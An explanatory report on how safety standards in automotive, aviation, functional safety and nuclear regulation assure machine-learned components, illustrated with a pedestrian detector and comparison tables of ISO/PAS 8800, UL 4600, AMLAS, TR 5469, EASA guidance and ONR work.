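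The other measure ranks these two changes correctly, scoring the missing pedestrian 0.3 and the other change 0.02. But it gives a score of 1 to a single faulty pixel that turns from black to white, more than three times the score for the missing pedestrian. Neither measure gives engineers a distance at which the picture becomes dangerous.

A large certified distance, like a pixel certificate, does not mean that the label is correct. Dong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is perfectly robust but useless because it answers "dog" to every input.

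Engineers can get closer to a real margin by using quantities with physical units. Suppose they gradually darken a test track and the detector's miss rate passes their limit at 20 lux of light. If they allow the car to drive itself only above 60 lux, it has a threefold margin for light. They can do the same for rain or for the distance at which the car first detects a person. The car in Tempe detected the woman at more than twice its stopping distance, which was a large margin, but its software failed to use it.

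Physical margins of this kind still depend on a failure rate, since engineers must decide how many misses are too many at 20 lux. They also treat one condition at a time. A detector that passes at 60 lux and passes in light rain may fail when a man in a dark coat crosses a wet road in both. The three measures compare as follows:

| | Fault count | Failure rate | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| What engineers need | A list of units that either work or fail, and a fault model | A definition of failure, the frequency of each operating condition, and either many independent demands or a justified prior | A scale on which more always means closer to failure, and the point on it where failure begins |
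| What it ranks | Designs, by how many faulty units they survive | Components, by how often they fail in stated conditions | Parts, by how far normal use is from failure |
| What it misses | Errors with nothing broken, and how often faults occur | Failures too rare to test for, poor performance in one condition hidden by the average, and changes in the environment | Failures from unusual combinations of conditions, and errors that already occur in normal use |

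## What do current standards ask of learned components?

Some of the main standards and regulatory documents for learned components require the developer to argue that a particular product is safe, and set no assurance levels. Others keep the lettered or numbered levels used for conventional software but bar learned components from the strictest ones. None grades learned components by how many faults they tolerate. Several of the documents were still drafts in late 2026.

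### Road vehicles: a separate argument for each project

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, in 2024. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue sooner than a full standard. It adds to ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers functional insufficiencies.

ISO/PAS 8800 gives principles for building "a project-specific assurance argument" instead of detailed requirements for learned components. Its drafters decided that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements on the process or product characteristics" that would make the remaining risk acceptably low. Engineers at the consultancy Critical Systems Labs quote this central passage in their slides, *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace* (Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2025). A process requirement might be a minimum number of images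 taken at dusk, and a product requirement might be a maximum miss rate. Because the drafters could set neither kind for learned components in general, they had no basis for a table that requires more at Level D than at Level B.

ISO 26262 still applies to the rest of the car, so hazards keep their levels from A to D, and carmakers can still assign a Level D requirement entirely to a conventional monitor.

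UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, also relies on a safety case. It was first published in 2020 and reached its third edition in 2023. It lists the subjects a safety case must cover but sets no pass mark, so developers have to justify the risk they accept and any risk reduction they attribute to a monitor.

Joyce and colleagues recommend ISO/PAS 8800 as an interim solution for aerospace, rail and nuclear power too, because little of it is specific to cars. One drawback is that buyers and regulators cannot compare two products by their letter ratings and have to read both assurance arguments. Another is that each new version of a learned model may weaken the argument, and new versions may arrive every few months or weeks, whereas conventional software changed every few years.

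### AMLAS: building the argument in six stages

Researchers at the University of York developed a method for writing such arguments, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates it on a road-sign detector. Each stage of AMLAS has a template argument with blanks for project details. The method is mainly for components trained on labelled examples before use, and does not target large language models. Borg and colleagues used it for SMIRK, the simulated braking system.

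For the example car's pedestrian detector, the stages might go as follows:

1. Set the scope. The car's safety analysis requires it to stop for anyone standing in its path on a town road, in daylight, at up to 30 mph. The engineers work out what the detector has to contribute.
2. Write requirements for the detector. It must report a person by the time they are 35 metres ahead, in all but 1 case in 1,000. The engineers argue that this is enough for the car to stop.
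3. Specify and check the data. The images must include people in wheelchairs and people in dark coats, and the engineers keep separate sets for training, development and verification.
4. Train the network, and justify the choice of design and training method.
5. Verify the network on cases it has not seen. If it finds 3,000 independent people without a miss, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000.
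6. Install the network in the car, and check that it still meets the requirements with the real camera and computer.

If verification shows that the detector misses people in the rain, the engineers may have to change the requirements, collect more images and train it again.

The resulting claim is that, on town roads in daylight at up to 30 mph, the detector reports more than 999 of every 1,000 people in time, with 95 per cent confidence, and that this is good enough for the car to meet its braking requirement. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for this kind of argument.

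The claim has no lettered or numbered level because AMLAS defines none. How strict the claim is depends on the safety requirement the engineers start with. One team could use AMLAS to justify a detector that misses 1 in 1,000 and another to justify one that misses 1 in 100,000, so "developed with AMLAS" does not indicate how good a detector is.

Paterson and colleagues separate safety from accuracy because the harm from an error depends on where it happens. For example, a car on a motorway might correctly recognise a stop sign meant only for drivers leaving at the next junction, but misjudge the sign's position. If the car then stops on the main carriageway, it may cause a crash.

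### Functional safety: where the AI sits

Engineers who use IEC 61508 can consult ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that gives information but sets no requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies each use of AI in two ways. The usage level, from A to D, describes how closely the AI is involved in safety. At Level A, the AI is part of the safety-related system. At Level B, engineers use it only during development. At Level C, it can affect the safety function indirectly, and at Level D, it cannot affect that function at all. The technology class, from I to III, describes how far engineers can justify the AI's safety. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class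 I. They are not sufficient for Class II, but engineers can still identify the properties the AI needs and ways to show that it has them. For Class III, engineers cannot yet do this.

Adding a monitor can change a learned component's usage level. If the car depends on the learned detector to brake for people, the detector is at Level A. If the safety claim depends on a conventional emergency brake and the learned system only drives the car, the learned system is at Level C, because bad driving makes the brake intervene more often. Unlike Safety Integrity Levels, usage levels do not rank quality, and one scale cannot be converted into the other.

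ISO and IEC are preparing a successor to TR 5469, a technical specification called TS 22440, whose first part is to contain requirements. BSI, the British standards body, describes its scope as the same. The third part contains worked examples, and the comment period on a committee draft of it closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

### Aviation: existing levels with a ceiling

In March 2024, EASA, the European aviation regulator, published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning as guidance that it can apply to individual projects before binding rules exist. Two levels determine whether an objective is mandatory, mandatory with an independent check, or up to the applicant. The AI level describes how the system shares work with people, from assisting them (Level 1) to cooperating with them and making some decisions (Level 2). The assurance level depends on how severe a failure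 would be. For example, a system that only advises a pilot has a low AI level but may need a high assurance level.

Existing assurance levels therefore carry over only partly to learned components. For aircraft, EASA will "initially accept only applications" in which every part of the learned component is at Level C or below, citing its limited operating experience with its guidance and the lack of accepted methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives at higher levels.

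EASA adds that "no assurance level reduction should be performed for items within AI/ML constituents", where a constituent is the learned model together with the processing around it. ARP4754's credit for independent parts therefore does not apply inside a constituent, so a developer cannot use the redundancy of three voting networks to justify a lower level for each.

The restriction does not appear to rule out credit for a conventional part outside the constituent. EASA still refers applicants to ARP4754B, the current version, to set levels. Where a failure would be catastrophic, the ceiling allows a learned component only as a Level C member alongside a conventional part at Level A.

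EASA also lets developers use a monitor with a conventional backup to compensate when they cannot fully explain a network's outputs or meet all the objectives for its training, if this reduces the remaining risk enough. A monitor cannot make up for gaps in the safety assessment, information security or ethics work.

SAE International and EUROCAE, which publish many of the standards that aviation engineers use, are writing a joint standard for developing learned components. In the slides SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee describes a draft that also adjusts its objectives to the severity of a failure and also stops at Level C for aircraft. It covers only networks that developers train on labelled data and then leave unchanged in service. For ground systems such as air traffic control, the draft allows higher levels than EASA does. These systems use two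 numbered scales, AL and SWAL, and 1 is the strictest level on both:

| | Aircraft | Ground, AL scale | Ground, SWAL scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA, Issue 02 | C | AL 4 | SWAL 3 |
| SAE and EUROCAE, 2025 draft | C | AL 3 | SWAL 2 |

The list of objectives in Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning groups the ground-system levels AL 3 and SWAL 2 with the airborne Level C, so Issue 02 is stricter about learned components in ground systems than in aircraft.

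The joint standard missed its target of June 2026, which the committee set while dealing with about 1,800 comments from its first ballot. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

EASA's rules are also changing. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it presents as a response to the EU AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace, these cover Level 1 and Level 2 AI, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to each area of aviation. In June EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, open for comment until 12 August. It extends the paper to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and to operations where there may be no human present.

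EASA gives more credit for independent checks of software tools than of aircraft parts. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) argued that an AI tool may need no qualification if people or other tools fully and independently verify its output. An organisation that relies on the output in safety-related work without such checks should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

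### The same detector on an airliner

Suppose an aircraft maker uses the pedestrian detector to stop a taxiing airliner for ground staff, and the safety assessment classifies a missed person as hazardous. The function then needs Level B, which is higher than EASA allows for the detector. The maker could add a conventional lidar monitor. If the maker showed that the monitor and the detector were independent in function and design, both could be at Level C.

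The maker also has to connect the detector's test results to the safety assessment. EASA suggests taking the network's error rate on its training data and adding an upper limit on the generalisation gap, which is how much worse the error rate is on new data. If the detector misses 0.4 per cent of people in the training images and the gap is at most 0.5 percentage points, it should miss no more than 0.9 per cent of people in service.

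EASA cautions that these figures are averages, so the maker has to find the conditions where errors are concentrated, such as dusk, and add limits or other protection there. EASA also acknowledges that connecting probabilities from machine learning to safety analyses is difficult and needs more research.

If the aircraft meets a person in its path once in 10,000 flight hours, the detector would miss someone 0.0001 × 0.009 = 0.0000009 times per hour. That is nine times the limit of one in ten million for hazardous conditions. The monitor therefore has to catch at least eight of every nine people the detector misses, assuming that every person missed by both is hit.

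The resulting claim is that the detector is a Level C component that misses at most 0.9 per cent of people on average in stated conditions, and that an independent Level C monitor catches most of the people the detector misses. Level C describes the development work, and the maker has to justify the miss rate separately.

### Nuclear power: grading the difficulty

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) commissioned the consultancy Adelard to study how it should regulate AI. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021) combines the importance of a function for safety with the AI's autonomy to give an "assurance challenge level" from 1 to 4:

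| Importance for safety | AI advises an operator | AI acts under supervision | AI acts alone for part of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Medium | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| High | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adelard calls the table illustrative, and ONR has not adopted it as a rule. An automatic braking system that acts without the driver would be at level 4, and one that only sounds a warning would be at level 3. A higher level means that the system is harder to assure, not that the developer has done better work. Adelard suggests starting with the easier levels and using that experience to prepare for the harder ones.

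The study also proposes three levels of understanding:

- At level 1, the people responsible know how reliable the system is and how its makers measured this.
- At level 2, they also know what the training data cover and, broadly, why the system makes its decisions.
- At level 3, they can go through past and hypothetical decisions in detail.

Adelard considered level 3 beyond most commercial products of the time. The required level would depend on how autonomous and safety-critical the system was.

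ONR (2026) has since completed a seven-month trial in which the regulator and industry worked through two AI applications, one in computer vision and one in data classification. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), an update of its earlier plan for ONR, warns that success depends on research well beyond the nuclear industry because the technology is still immature.

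The main documents compare as follows:

| Document | Status in late 2026 | What it grades | Levels for the learned part | Effect of redundancy or a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published 2024 | Nothing in general; each project makes its own argument | None of its own | Developers justify any credit in their argument |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | Nothing in general; lists what a safety case must cover | None of its own | Developers justify any credit in their safety case |
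| AMLAS | Published method | Nothing; guides data, training and verification | None | Can change the requirements for the learned part |
| TR 5469 | Published 2024; successor in preparation | The role of the AI and how far engineers can justify it | Its own usage levels and technology classes | Can move the AI out of the safety function |
| EASA, Issue 02 | Guidance; Issue 03 proposed | Development work, by severity and by AI level | Up to C on aircraft | No reduction inside the learned part; can compensate for some gaps in evidence |
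| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | Development work, by severity | Up to C on aircraft | Cannot raise the ceiling |
| Adelard's study for ONR | Research | Importance for safety and autonomy | Its own four levels, as an illustration | No set credit |

### Where assessors and developers disagree

Engineers disagree about how much testing can establish. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues that statistical testing alone cannot meet EASA's objectives, because no finite set of tests can show that a network is correct on every input. It suggests formal verification, in which a program proves that a network has a stated property. Researchers used this approach to prove ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

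The SAE and EUROCAE committee puts more weight on measured performance. According to its slides, safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This approach is easier to apply to the pedestrian detector, because a proof would need a full definition of a pedestrian, which nobody can write. But it can support a claim of a low error rate only if developers have enough test data to demonstrate that rate.

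The committee also treats a finished model as ordinary software, which is qualified if it is correct and not otherwise. Approval is a yes-or-no decision, although the detector can fail more or less often. A network that misses 0.9 per cent of people is "correct" if the requirement allows 1 per cent and "incorrect" if it allows 0.5 per cent, so whoever sets the requirement decides most of the safety question. The committee treats the sensors and processors as hardware with random faults, which engineers can still count.

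Developers also complain that they are given objectives without methods for meeting them. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) that regulators have not said which tools and methods to use for several of EASA's objectives. They also find little guidance on turning assumptions about how an aircraft will operate into requirements for a network.

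A standard list of methods for each level would make approval more predictable, but it would be hard to justify. Adelard's 2021 study found little theory connecting the techniques that standards such as IEC 61508 recommend to the reliability of the finished system. The experts who wrote such lists relied on their experience assessing systems and did not fully record their reasons. Even a technique that improves systems on average may do little for a particular one, so developers still need evidence about their own system. Nobody has comparable experience with learned components. If a committee required 10,000 dusk images at Level D and 100,000 at Level C, it would have no record of past detectors showing that the extra images made a detector safe enough for Level C.
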